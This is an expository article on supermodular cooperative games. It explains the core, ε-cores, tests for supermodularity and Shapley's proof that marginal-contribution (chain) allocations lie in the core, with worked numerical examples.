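# Supermodular cooperative games: sharing value by marginal contributions when coalition values are known or estimated

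## Coalitions, allocations and the core

Cooperative game theory studies how people or firms who produce something together can divide what they have made. It starts from how much each group of participants could make if it worked alone, and does not model their moves or bargaining. A cooperative game is supermodular if a participant adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In these games, participants can always divide the total so that no group would do better on its own, and finding one such division takes only a few subtractions.

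### Games and allocations

A cooperative game consists of a set N of *players* and a *value function* v. Any subset S of N is a *coalition*, and v(S) is the amount that S can make alone, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition.

In one three-player game, players 1 and 3 each make 10 alone, and player 2 makes 20. Players 1 and 2 together make 40, players 1 and 3 make 30, players 2 and 3 make 40, and all three make 100.

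Describing a coalition S by a single number, v(S), requires two idealised assumptions. The first is that members can pass value among themselves without loss, which game theorists call *transferable* value. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, explains this with money, which transfers payoff between players one for one. The second is that v(S) does not depend on what players outside S do. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) interprets v(S) as the most that S can guarantee itself whatever those players do. This assumption fits poorly when, for example, two firms' joint profit depends on whether their rivals merge, and game theorists have other models for such cases.

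An *allocation* is a list of payments, one per player, that adds up to v(N). For a coalition S, u(S) is the total paid to its members, and the *deficit* v(S) − u(S) is the amount by which that total falls short of what S could make alone. The deficit is negative when S gets more than it could make alone. Most of the literature calls this quantity the *excess*, but *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) uses that word for u(S) − v(S), which has the opposite sign.

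### The core

The *core* is the set of allocations under which no coalition has a positive deficit, that is, u(S) ≥ v(S) for every S and u(N) = v(N). Here are two ways to divide the 100 in the three-player example, each checked against all seven coalitions.

| Coalition | Value alone | Payments under (30, 40, 30) | Deficit | Payments under (70, 20, 10) | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 10 | 30 | −20 | 70 | −60 |
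| {2} | 20 | 40 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| {3} | 10 | 30 | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 40 | 70 | −30 | 90 | −50 |
| {1,3} | 30 | 60 | −30 | 80 | −50 |
| {2,3} | 40 | 70 | −30 | 30 | **10** |
| {1,2,3} | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The allocation (30, 40, 30) is in the core. The allocation (70, 20, 10) is not, although no single player could do better alone. It gives players 2 and 3 a total of 30, but they could make 40 as a pair. If they left together, they could split the extra 10 and both be better off.

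The whole core is easy to find for three players. The total is always 100, so paying {2,3} at least 40 means paying player 1 at most 60. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 70 and player 3 at most 60. The core therefore consists of every division of the 100 that gives player 1 between 10 and 60, player 2 between 20 and 70, and player 3 between 10 and 60.

### Games with an empty core

Some games have no core allocation at all. The standard example is the three-player majority game, in which a player alone makes 0, any two players make 1, and all three also make 1. Suppose an allocation (u₁, u₂, u₃) were in the core. Each pair must then get at least 1:

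u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1, u₁ + u₃ ≥ 1, u₂ + u₃ ≥ 1.

Each player appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them gives 2(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) ≥ 3. But the payments add up to v(N) = 1, so the left side equals 2, and no allocation can satisfy all three pairs.

The instability is visible in a version of the game that Shapley and Shubik (1963) analysed in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, where each pair makes 3 and so do all three players together. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree on 1.5 each. Player 3, who has nothing, can offer player 1 a split of 1.9 to 1.1, and both gain. Player 2, who now has nothing, can offer player 3 an even split of 1.5 each, and again both gain. Player 1 is then left with nothing and can start again. Merging never reduces total value in this game, since a pair that takes in the third player still makes 3, so the absence of losses from merging is not enough to guarantee a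 non-empty core.

The core is empty here because pairs can make too much on their own. Shapley and Shubik kept the total at 3 and lowered what a pair can make. When a pair makes 2, the core is the single allocation (1, 1, 1). When a pair makes 1, the core is a large hexagon in the triangle of possible divisions, and when a pair makes 0, it contains every division that gives nobody a negative amount. Derks, Peters and Sudhölter (2013), in *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games*, treat the same family with the total set at 1 and find that the core is non-empty exactly when a pair makes at most 2/3. The addition above gives the same threshold, because if a pair makes α, the three inequalities add up to 2 ≥ 3α.

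This trick is a case of a general test. The test gives each coalition a weight of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as fractions of each player's time. If the weighted sum of coalition values exceeds v(N) for some choice of weights, the core is empty, by the same kind of addition as before. In the majority game, giving each pair a weight of 1/2 yields 3/2, while v(N) is 1. The converse is harder to prove. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) states that a game has a core if no such weighted sum exceeds v(N). The theorem settles whether a core allocation exists, but checking every choice of weights is a lot of work, and a positive answer does not provide an allocation.

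### Allowing a small deficit

When the core is empty, every allocation leaves some coalition with a deficit, but the definition of the core can be relaxed to allow deficits up to a limit. For a number ε ≥ 0, the *ε-core* is the set of allocations under which no coalition has a deficit above ε. At ε = 0 it is the core. If a coalition that leaves has to spend ε on setting up alone, no coalition gains by leaving an allocation in the ε-core. The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε ≥ 0 at which it is non-empty.

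In the majority game, equal shares of 1/3 give each pair 2/3, a deficit of 1/3. No allocation does better. Whatever the payments are, the deficits of the three pairs add up to

3 − 2(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) = 3 − 2 = 1,

so their average is always 1/3 and the largest of them cannot be smaller than that. It equals 1/3 only when all three deficits do, which forces equal shares. The least core is the single allocation (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), at ε = 1/3.

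Equal shares are best here only because the players are alike. Iñarra and colleagues give a game with a total of 42 in which the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} make 20, 30 and 40, and a single player makes nothing. Equal shares of 14 leave {2,3} with a deficit of 12. The pair deficits add up to 90 − 84 = 6 under any allocation, so the largest deficit is smallest when each pair has a deficit of 2, as in the allocation (4, 14, 24).

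If ε must be at least 0, the least core of a game with a non-empty core is the core itself. Derks and colleagues instead describe the least core as the intersection of all non-empty ε-cores. This intersection can be much smaller than the core if ε can be negative and the empty coalition and N, whose deficits are always 0, are left out. In the running example, it is the single allocation (30, 40, 30), which gives every non-empty coalition smaller than N at least 20 more than its value. Garcia-Segador and colleagues let the allowance vary between coalitions and minimise the sum of the squared allowances. A single ε is more useful for finding how badly any coalition can fare, because it bounds the worst case.

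### Stability without fairness

Under a core allocation, no coalition can make its members better off in total by leaving. This guarantee is strong because it covers every possible group, not just individuals, but it applies only to leaving.

Players 1 and 3 in the running example are interchangeable because swapping their names changes no coalition's value. Yet the core contains both (60, 30, 10) and (10, 30, 60). In each allocation, one of these two players gets six times as much as the other, and no coalition can gain by breaking away. Serrano remarks that the core is usually a large set and includes payoffs that treat players very differently. The allocation the players end up with depends on bargaining, custom or whoever divides the value.

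Even if the core contains only one allocation, that allocation may not be fair either. Suppose one person owns a left shoe, two others own a right shoe each, and a pair of shoes sells for 10. The left-shoe owner can make 10 with either of the others, so each of those pairs must get at least 10 in total. Since there is only 10 to share, the only core allocation gives the left-shoe owner all of it, and many people would object to that. Derks and colleagues interpret the core as a kind of fairness: if one coalition gets at least its worth, it is only fair that all coalitions do. This is a thin sense of fairness between coalitions, and it does not help to choose between (60, 30, 10) and (10, 30, 60).

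### Sharing costs

The same ideas apply when the players divide a cost. Let c(S) be the cost of serving coalition S alone, and let the charges add up to c(N). A coalition now has reason to leave if it pays too much, so the core condition reverses to u(S) ≤ c(S), and the deficit becomes u(S) − c(S), the amount by which S overpays.

Suppose an airline with small aircraft needs a runway that costs 60, and an airline with large aircraft needs one that costs 100 and would serve both. In the core, the small airline pays at most 60 and the large one at most 100. The charges add up to 100, so the small airline can pay anything from 0 to 60, and the large one pays the rest. Derks and colleagues call the set of allocations that give every coalition at most its worth the *anticore*, so the core of a cost problem is the anticore of the function c. Cost problems need no separate theory, because setting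 v = −c and counting charges as negative payments brings back the original definitions. A result about contributions that rise with the size of the group then becomes one about added costs that fall.

### Where the ideas come from

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the core of an exchange economy in 1881, under the name "final settlements". Donald Gillies usually gets the credit for introducing the core to game theory. According to Garcia-Segador and colleagues, he did so while studying another solution concept, and Lloyd Shapley then made his work popular. But Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley defined the core first, in 1955. According to the American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007*, it is common to credit both men.

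The ε-core goes back to Shapley and Shubik's *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966). They dropped the usual assumption that traders' preferences are convex (roughly, that traders like a mixture of goods at least as well as extremes) and showed that with enough traders the economy still has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset. For the least core, Derks and colleagues cite *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977), which studies how the core and the ε-core relate to several other solutions.

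### Finding an allocation, and trusting the values

All these definitions range over every coalition, and twenty players form more than a million coalitions. Computing a value for each one and then searching for payments that satisfy them all would be laborious. Supermodular games are the clearest case in which one can instead write down a core allocation directly from a handful of values. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the cores of these games have an especially regular structure.

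The coalition values may also be wrong. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) distinguishes values that depend on an unknown state of the world from values that people merely know imprecisely. In an example of imprecise knowledge from Garcia-Segador and colleagues, four companies use a market study to estimate what each coalition would earn. The estimates for the single companies are 32, 25, 27 and 16. These add up to 100, the estimate for all four together, so the only allocation that leaves no single company short pays each its own estimate. Companies 2, 3 and 4 then receive a total of 68, but the estimate for those three as a coalition is 88, so the estimated game has an empty core. The true game may have an empty core too, or the market study may have got a few numbers wrong, and the estimates alone can't show which. The companies still have to divide the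 money using only these estimates. How large a deficit can a coalition then suffer, measured against the true values?

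## Supermodularity: increasing marginal returns

In the running example, player 1 makes 10 alone, adds 20 by joining player 2 (raising the value from 20 to 40), and adds 60 by joining players 2 and 3 (raising it from 40 to 100). Player i's *marginal contribution* to a coalition S is the amount v(S∪{i}) − v(S) that the player adds by joining it. A game is *supermodular* if no player's marginal contribution falls as the coalition gains members.

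### Three forms of the condition

The *marginal form* puts this definition into symbols. For all coalitions S ⊆ T and every player i outside T,

v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T∪{i}) − v(T).

The *local form* asks for the same thing only when T has one more member than S. For every coalition S and any two players i and j outside it,

v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≤ v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}).

The *set form* does not mention single players at all. For any two coalitions S and T,

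v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T).

These conditions are equivalent. *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* (Palit and Yoshida, 2026) proves this for *submodular* functions, which satisfy the reversed inequalities, by showing that each condition implies the next and the last implies the first. The same proof works here with the signs flipped.

*The set form implies the local form.* The sets S∪{i} and S∪{j} have union S∪{i,j} and intersection S, so the set form gives v(S∪{i}) + v(S∪{j}) ≤ v(S∪{i,j}) + v(S). Rearranging gives the local form.

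*The local form implies the marginal form.* We can turn S into T by adding the missing players one at a time. By the local form, player i's marginal contribution does not fall at any step, so it is at least as large for T as for S.

*The marginal form implies the set form.* Adding the players in S but not in T to S∩T, one at a time, produces S. Adding them to T in the same order produces S∪T. At every step, the coalition built from T contains the one built from S∩T, so by the marginal form each player adds at least as much value to the former. Summing over the steps gives v(S) − v(S∩T) ≤ v(S∪T) − v(T), which rearranges to the set form.

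The lecture slides *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) list a fourth equivalent form. If several players join S together, they add at least the sum of what each would add by joining S without the others.

The local form is the easiest to check by hand. Write it as

v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S) ≥ 0,

where the left side is the amount by which j's presence raises i's marginal contribution. The running example has six such inequalities.

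| Players i and j | Coalition S | Left side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ∅ | 40 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 10 |
| 1 and 3 | ∅ | 30 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 2 and 3 | ∅ | 40 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 1 and 2 | {3} | 100 − 30 − 40 + 10 = 40 |
| 1 and 3 | {2} | 100 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 40 |
| 2 and 3 | {1} | 100 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 40 |

All six are positive, so the game is supermodular.

### The name "convex game"

Game theorists usually call these games *convex*, a name that Studený and Kroupa (2014) trace to Shapley in *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions*. For a convex function f of one variable, the increment f(x + h) − f(x) never shrinks as x rises. In a supermodular game, the amount a player adds to v likewise never shrinks as the coalition they join grows. RAND's summary of Shapley's *Cores of Convex Games* describes the incentives for joining a coalition as increasing with its size.

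The name "convex" causes some confusion across fields. Palit and Yoshida note that in combinatorial optimisation, submodular functions are the discrete analogue of convex functions. Madiman (2008), in *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory*, follows the game theorists and calls submodular games "concave".

### Two conditions with which it is easily confused

A game is *superadditive* if disjoint coalitions never lose by merging: v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) whenever S∩T = ∅. Every supermodular game is superadditive, since the set form reduces to this inequality when S and T are disjoint and v(∅) = 0. But the definition of superadditivity doesn't cover coalitions that overlap. The majority game, whose core is empty, is superadditive but not supermodular, because player 1 adds 1 on joining player 2 and nothing on joining players 2 and 3.

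If each pair makes α instead of 1, the game is superadditive for every α from 0 to 1, but its core is non-empty only when α is at most 2/3, the threshold found earlier. With one player already present, the local form of supermodularity is 1 − α − α + 0 ≥ 0, so the game is supermodular only when α is at most 1/2. At α = 0.6, the core is non-empty even though the game is not supermodular, so supermodularity is not necessary for a non-empty core. The next section proves that it is sufficient.

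The term "supermodular game" has a different meaning in non-cooperative game theory. There, each player chooses an action, such as a price, and when one player chooses a higher action, the others gain more from raising theirs. Both kinds of game involve complementarity, but the non-cooperative kind has no coalition values, and its theory concerns equilibria rather than the core.

### Families of supermodular games

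In an additive game, each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition they join, so all the supermodularity inequalities hold as equalities. Adding or subtracting an additive game therefore doesn't change whether another game is supermodular. The sum of two supermodular games is also supermodular, because adding their inequalities gives the inequalities for the sum.

**Unanimity games.** The unanimity game of a non-empty set A of players is worth 1 to any coalition that contains all of A, and 0 to the others. The set form holds in all three cases. If neither S nor T contains A, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If exactly one does, the left side is 1, and S∪T contains A, so the right side is at least 1. If both do, then so do S∪T and S∩T, and both sides are 2.

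Grabisch and Kroupa (2018) recall in *The cone of supermodular games on finite distributive lattices* that every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. In the running example, the weights are 10, 20 and 10 for the single players, 10 for each pair and 30 for all three players. None of them is negative, which proves again that the game is supermodular.

A supermodular game can have negative weights. Suppose there are three players and every non-empty coalition S is worth |S| − 1. This game is supermodular, but while each pair has weight 1, the full set has weight −1. So combining unanimity games with positive weights does not produce every supermodular game. Grabisch and Kroupa report that Shapley listed 37 basic games for four players, and that every four-player supermodular game is a sum of non-negative multiples of these plus an additive game. He noted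 that little can be said for larger numbers of players.

**Convex functions of an additive measure.** If each player i has a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, w(S) is the total weight of S, and f is a convex function with f(0) = 0, then the game v(S) = f(w(S)) is supermodular. Player i adds f(w(S) + wᵢ) − f(w(S)) by joining S. This amount does not shrink as S grows, because w(S) does not fall and f is convex. With f(x) = x² and every weight equal to 1, a player who joins k others adds 2k + 1.

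This family is large but does not contain every supermodular game. Studený and Kroupa give a four-player counterexample in which all four players make 2, any three players make 1, the pair {1,2} makes 1, and every other coalition makes nothing. Suppose this game had the form f(w(S)). A convex function that starts at 0 is strictly increasing once it is positive. Since {1,2} and {1,2,3} both make 1, player 3 must have weight 0. But then {1,2,4} has the same weight as all four players, so it would have to make 2 rather than 1.

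**Bankruptcy games.** Several creditors have claims on an estate E that is too small to pay them all. A coalition can count on whatever remains after everyone else has received their claim in full, or on nothing if the others' claims exhaust the estate. If C is the sum of all claims and c(S) the sum of the claims in S, then

v(S) = max(0, E − (C − c(S))) = max(0, c(S) − (C − E)).

This is a convex function of c(S), and it equals 0 at c(S) = 0 because C ≥ E, so the previous argument applies. For example, if the estate is 200 and the claims are 100, 200 and 300, the creditor with the largest claim is guaranteed nothing alone, adds 100 by joining the creditor who claims 200, and adds 200 by joining both others.

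Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*, name bankruptcy games and airport games, which generalise the runway problem, among the key examples of convex games. Suppose airline i needs a runway that costs cᵢ, and a coalition pays for the longest runway its members need. A new airline adds its own cost minus the largest cost already present, or nothing if that is negative. Because the largest cost cannot fall as the coalition grows, the cost a new airline adds does not increase. The game v = −c, where c is the coalition's cost, is therefore supermodular.

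Madiman's example comes from data compression. Several people each hold one of a set of correlated data sources and must compress it separately for a common receiver. Let v(S) be the information in the sources of S that the receiver cannot infer from the sources outside S. The members of S must together send at least this much. When source i joins S, it adds the information in i that cannot be inferred from the sources still outside. This amount never falls as S grows, because fewer sources remain outside. A core allocation is a set of transmission rates with the smallest possible total.

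### Why diminishing returns break the condition

All these examples have complementary players. When players duplicate each other's work, as two sensors in the same room do, marginal contributions fall. Suppose v(S) = √|S|. Each player makes 1 alone, so the separate values of n players sum to n, but together they make only √n. With two or more players, no allocation can give everyone at least 1, so the core is empty. Four players have a total of 2 to share. Equal shares leave each single player with a deficit of 0.5, and no other division makes the largest deficit smaller.

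Every submodular game that is not additive has an empty core, as in the square-root example. In a submodular game, player i adds at most v({i}) to any coalition, so v(N) is at most the sum of the separate values. A core allocation requires v(N) to be at least that sum. If a core allocation exists, the two are therefore equal, and each player i must add exactly v({i}) in every order of joining. Every coalition appears at some stage of some order, so the game is additive.

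### Games with values 0 and 1

In many games, a coalition either succeeds and has value 1 (*winning*) or fails and has value 0 (*losing*), as when a committee votes on a motion or a machine either runs or doesn't. Suppose that v(N) = 1 and that the game is *monotone*, meaning that adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Then the game is supermodular exactly when it is a unanimity game.

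For the converse, let S and T be winning coalitions in a supermodular game. The set form gives v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) = 2. No value exceeds 1, so both terms on the left equal 1, and S∩T is winning. Intersecting all the winning coalitions one after another therefore gives a winning coalition A, which is not empty because it is winning. Every winning coalition contains A, and every coalition that contains A is winning because the game is monotone, so the game is the unanimity game of A.

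Supermodularity therefore requires a single set of players who are each indispensable and together sufficient. A process that can succeed in two separate ways is not supermodular. In the majority game, {1,2} and {1,3} both win, but player 1 alone does not. The shoe game of the previous section, with its values divided by 10, fails for the same reason, although its core is not empty.

Supermodularity is also easy to check for games of this kind. Let A be the set of players whose individual removal from N leaves a losing coalition. If A wins, the game is the unanimity game of A. Otherwise, it is not supermodular. Given that the game is monotone, this check takes at most n + 1 coalition values.

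### The cost of checking every inequality

Without such special structure, a full check has to go through the local inequalities. There are n(n−1)/2 ways to choose the two players and 2ⁿ⁻² coalitions of the remaining players, which makes

n(n−1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻² = n(n−1)2ⁿ⁻³

inequalities. For 10 players that is 11,520, whereas the set form would require 465,751 comparisons even after leaving out pairs in which one coalition contains the other. For 32 players the local form has about 5.3 × 10¹¹ inequalities. A computer that checks a million per second would need about six days, after someone has supplied the 4.3 billion coalition values. If each value takes an experiment or a market study, the values are the real expense.

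None of the inequalities can be safely skipped, because Grabisch and Kroupa construct, for each one, a game that violates only that inequality. In a three-player version, with an additive game added to keep the values positive, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 11, 10 and 9 alone. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} are worth 20, the pair {2,3} is worth 19, and all three players together are worth 30. Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 less together than separately, which violates one inequality, and the other five hold.

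Once a game is known to be supermodular, finding the coalition with the largest deficit under a given allocation is comparatively easy. Maggiorano and colleagues point out that existing algorithms do it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. Establishing supermodularity is harder, so a proof from the structure of the problem, as for bankruptcy games, is very useful.

### Testing with fewer values

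A *tester* is an algorithm that can save effort by giving up certainty. It queries some of the values, chosen partly at random. It must accept every function that has the property and reject every function that is far from having it, each with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject functions that lack the property but are close to having it. Computer scientists state their results for submodular functions, but replacing v by −v turns them into results for supermodular functions. The number of queries a tester needs depends heavily on how "far" is defined.

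Under *Hamming distance*, a function is ε-far from supermodular if at least a fraction ε of its values must change, by any amount, to make it supermodular. In *Is submodularity testable?*, Seshadhri and Vondrák (2010) proposed the obvious tester, which checks random local inequalities and rejects if one fails. They proved that (1/ε) to the power √n log n samples are enough, up to a constant in the exponent. For large n, this is far below 2ⁿ but far above any polynomial in n.

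Seshadhri and Vondrák's proof repairs violations one by one. If the inequality for i, j and S fails by an amount d, raising the value of every coalition that contains S, i and j by d fixes it. This adds d times a unanimity game, which is supermodular, so the repair cannot create a new violation. A mirror-image repair changes the coalitions contained in S instead, and the proof uses whichever repair changes fewer values. A function with few violations can therefore be made supermodular with few changes, so a function that is far from supermodular must have many violations, which random sampling can find.

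Seshadhri and Vondrák also built a function that violates exactly one of the inequalities but needs about 2^(n/2) of its values changed to satisfy them all. Correcting one value alters the marginal contributions around it, so other values must change too.

For sixteen years nobody knew whether a better tester could manage with polynomially many queries. Palit and Yoshida ruled this out in November 2026 by proving that every tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries when ε is below 10⁻⁸ and n is large enough. They construct pairs of functions that disagree on a quarter of the coalitions, where one function has the property and the other is far from it with high probability. An algorithm can tell the two apart only after finding coalitions whose hidden random labels match, which takes exponentially many attempts in √n. The bound is weak at moderate sizes, since it passes a thousand queries only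 at about n = 2,500.

The two functions in each pair differ by only 2¹⁻ⁿ wherever they disagree, so they are close when distance accounts for the size of errors. The *ℓp distance* does this. For p = 1 it is the average absolute difference over all coalitions, and larger p gives more weight to large differences. For functions with values between 0 and 1, *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* (Blais and Bommireddi, 2016) gives a tester whose number of queries depends on ε and p but not on n. The tester relies on a theorem of Feldman and Vondrák that every such submodular function is close to one that depends on only a few of the players.

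In *Testing k-submodularity*, Haris and Palit (2026) found a similar contrast for a generalisation in which each element can join one of k groups or none. A constant number of queries is enough in ℓp distance. In Hamming distance, they could separately test the two local conditions that make up the property, but repairing one can undo repairs to the other. Restricting the values also helps, and Palit and Yoshida cite a tester by Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev that needs only polynomially many queries when the values are integers in a sufficiently small range.

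A game can be close to supermodular under either distance even if an allocation gives one coalition far less than its value. In the unanimity game of 32 players, the full set is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Raising the value of the pair {1,2} to 1 changes only one value in 4.3 billion, and the average change is equally small, so a tester may accept the game under either distance. Equal shares were in the core before the change. They give the pair 1/16, so after the change the pair has a deficit of 15/16.

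## Why paying marginal contributions gives a core allocation

Suppose the players of a supermodular game join one at a time, in any order, and each gets the value their arrival adds to the coalition. Then no coalition can do better on its own. Shapley proved this in his 1965 memorandum and published it as a journal article in 1971.

### The chain allocation

Number the players 1 to n in the order in which they join. The coalitions that form along the way are S₁ = {1}, S₂ = {1,2} and so on up to Sₙ = N. Together they make up a *chain*, and each of them is a *prefix* of the order. With S₀ = ∅, the *chain allocation* pays player i

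uᵢ = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁).

Most of the literature calls this list of payments a marginal vector. The payments to the first i players sum to v(Sᵢ) because the intermediate values cancel. Every prefix therefore gets exactly its own value, and all n players together get v(N).

In the running example, with the order 1, 2, 3, the prefixes are worth 10, 40 and 100, so the chain allocation is (10, 30, 60).

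To see why it is in the core, take any coalition T and list its members in the order in which they joined, as t₁, t₂, …, tₘ. When player tₖ joined, the earlier members of T were already present, possibly along with players outside T. So tₖ gets their marginal contribution to a full prefix, which contains t₁, …, tₖ₋₁. By the marginal form of supermodularity, this is at least what tₖ would add to those earlier members alone:

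payment to tₖ ≥ v({t₁, …, tₖ}) − v({t₁, …, tₖ₋₁}).

When we add these inequalities over all members of T, the left sides sum to u(T), and the intermediate values on the right cancel again, leaving v(T). Hence u(T) ≥ v(T), and since T was arbitrary, no coalition has a positive deficit. The proof follows Oyama and uses supermodularity only in the displayed inequality.

In the example, the members of T = {1,3} receive 70 in total, since player 1 gets 10 and player 3 gets 60 for joining players 1 and 2. On their own they could make only 10 + 20 = 30, because player 3 adds just 20 when joining player 1 alone. They receive 40 more than this because player 2's presence raises player 3's contribution from 20 to 60.

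In the majority game, the inequality is reversed for player 3, who adds 1 to {1} but nothing to {1,2}. Paying marginal contributions in the order 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 1, 0), so players 1 and 3 together get 0, although they could make 1 on their own.

The calculation needs the values of n prefixes, including v(N), the amount to be shared, which the players have to know anyway. That leaves n − 1 other values, or 19 for a game with twenty players. Using so few values relies on knowing beforehand that the game is supermodular, because the prefix values would not reveal a violation involving other coalitions.

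### Who gains from the order

A player's marginal contribution never falls when more players join before them, so a player gets the least by joining first and the most by joining last. Player i gets v({i}) by joining first, which is the least any core allocation can give them. By joining last, they get v(N) − v(N∖{i}). No core allocation can give them more, because the other players must get at least v(N∖{i}) between them. In the example, player 1 gets 10 by joining first and 60 by joining last, which are the two ends of player 1's range in the core.

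In a bankruptcy game, creditors who join later have higher priority. Suppose the estate is 200, the claims are 100, 200 and 300, and the creditors join in descending order of their claims. The prefixes are worth 0, 100 and 200, so the creditor who claims 300 gets nothing, the one who claims 200 gets 100, and the one who claims 100 gets the full 100. A court would divide the estate the same way if it paid the last creditor to join in full first, then the second to last, and so on until the money ran out.

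When the players share a cost, the advantage is a lower charge. If the airline with small aircraft joins first, it pays 60 for its runway and the other airline pays the remaining 40. If it joins second, the long runway already exists, so it pays nothing.

### A second proof, without an order

The first section described a test for a non-empty core that gives weights to coalitions. The result behind it is the *Bondareva–Shapley theorem*. Olga Bondareva proved it in 1963, and Shapley in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967) proved it independently. Write λ_S for the weight of coalition S, and call the weights *balanced* if they add up to 1 for each player, as the test requires. The theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if

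Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced choice of weights. A game that satisfies this condition is also called balanced.

Norde and Reijnierse (1999), in *A dual description of the class of games with a population monotonic allocation scheme*, interpret the weights as working hours and the values as hourly earnings. The condition then means that players cannot earn more by dividing their hour among smaller groups than by all working together for the whole hour.

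The first section showed that a violation of the inequality rules out a core allocation. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, as Grabisch notes in *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2009). The smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its value cannot be below v(N), since N is a coalition, and the core is non-empty exactly when this total equals v(N). By duality, the total also equals the largest value of Σ λ_S v(S) over all balanced weights. So if no such sum exceeds v(N), the smallest total is v(N) and the core is non-empty.

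We still have to show that a supermodular game passes the test. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025) recall in *On the set of balanced games* that it is enough to check *minimal* balanced collections, which are those that contain no smaller balanced collection. Each of these has only one possible set of weights. The weights are fractions because they are the only solution of linear equations with whole-number coefficients.

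Let q be a common denominator of the weights. We list each coalition S exactly qλ_S times, so every player belongs to exactly q of the listed coalitions, counting repeats. We want to show that the values on the list add up to at most q·v(N).

Two coalitions *cross* if neither contains the other. Whenever S and T on the list cross, we replace them with S∪T and S∩T. A player in both S and T is in both new coalitions, and a player in only one of them is in the union but not the intersection, so each player still appears q times. By the set form of supermodularity, the sum of the values does not fall.

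This procedure must end because each replacement raises the sum of the squared coalition sizes by 2|S∖T||T∖S|, which is at least 2, and that sum cannot exceed qn². When it ends, no two coalitions cross, so for any two, one contains the other.

Suppose some coalition A on the final list were neither empty nor N. Choose a player i in A and a player j outside it. Any listed coalition that contains j is not inside A, so it must contain A, and therefore i. Player i would then appear in A and in all q coalitions that contain j, but every player appears in exactly q coalitions. So the list consists of q copies of N and possibly some empty coalitions. Its value is q·v(N), and the original list was worth no more.

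In the running example, giving each pair a weight of 1/2 produces a list of the three pairs, with q = 2. Their values sum to 40 + 30 + 40 = 110. Replacing {1,2} and {1,3} by {1,2,3} and {1} raises the sum to 100 + 10 + 40 = 150. Now {1} and {2,3} cross, and replacing them by {1,2,3} and the empty coalition gives two copies of N, worth 200 in total.

For general games, the test soon becomes unmanageable. Zinchenko's *A Simple Way to Obtain the Sufficient Nonemptiness Conditions for Core of TU Game* compares the number of inequalities the test requires with the number that define supermodularity.

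| Players | Inequalities for a non-empty core | Inequalities for supermodularity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 41 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,291 | 80 |
| 6 | 200,213 | 240 |
| 7 | 132,422,035 | 672 |

Grabisch recommends a linear programming solver instead, which looks for an allocation directly. It still has to take account of every coalition's value.

### All the orders together

Three players can join in six orders, and each order gives a core allocation in the running example.

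| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

On a diagram of all possible divisions of the 100, the core is a hexagon, and these six allocations are its corners. A corner, or *vertex*, is a core allocation that does not lie halfway between two other core allocations.

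A chain allocation u in the core must be a vertex of the core. Suppose u is the midpoint of two core allocations x and y. Both x and y pay each prefix at least its value, and their average, u, pays it exactly its value. So x and y must each pay every prefix exactly its value. The payments to successive prefixes determine every player's payment, so x and y both equal u.

The core of a supermodular game has no vertices other than the chain allocations. Oyama's proof uses the *tight* coalitions of a core allocation, those that get exactly their value. In a supermodular game, the union and the intersection of two tight coalitions are also tight. For a given vertex, the proof takes the longest possible chain of tight coalitions from ∅ to N. If each step adds one player, the vertex is the chain allocation for the order in which the players are added.

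Suppose instead that one step, from A to B, adds both i and j. If a tight coalition S contained i but not j, then (A∪S)∩B would be a tight coalition strictly between A and B, so the chain would not be the longest. The same holds with i and j exchanged, so every tight coalition contains both players or neither. A transfer between i and j therefore does not change the total any tight coalition gets, and if the transfer is small enough, every other coalition still gets at least its value. Making the same small transfer in each direction gives two core allocations with the original halfway between them, so the original is not a vertex.

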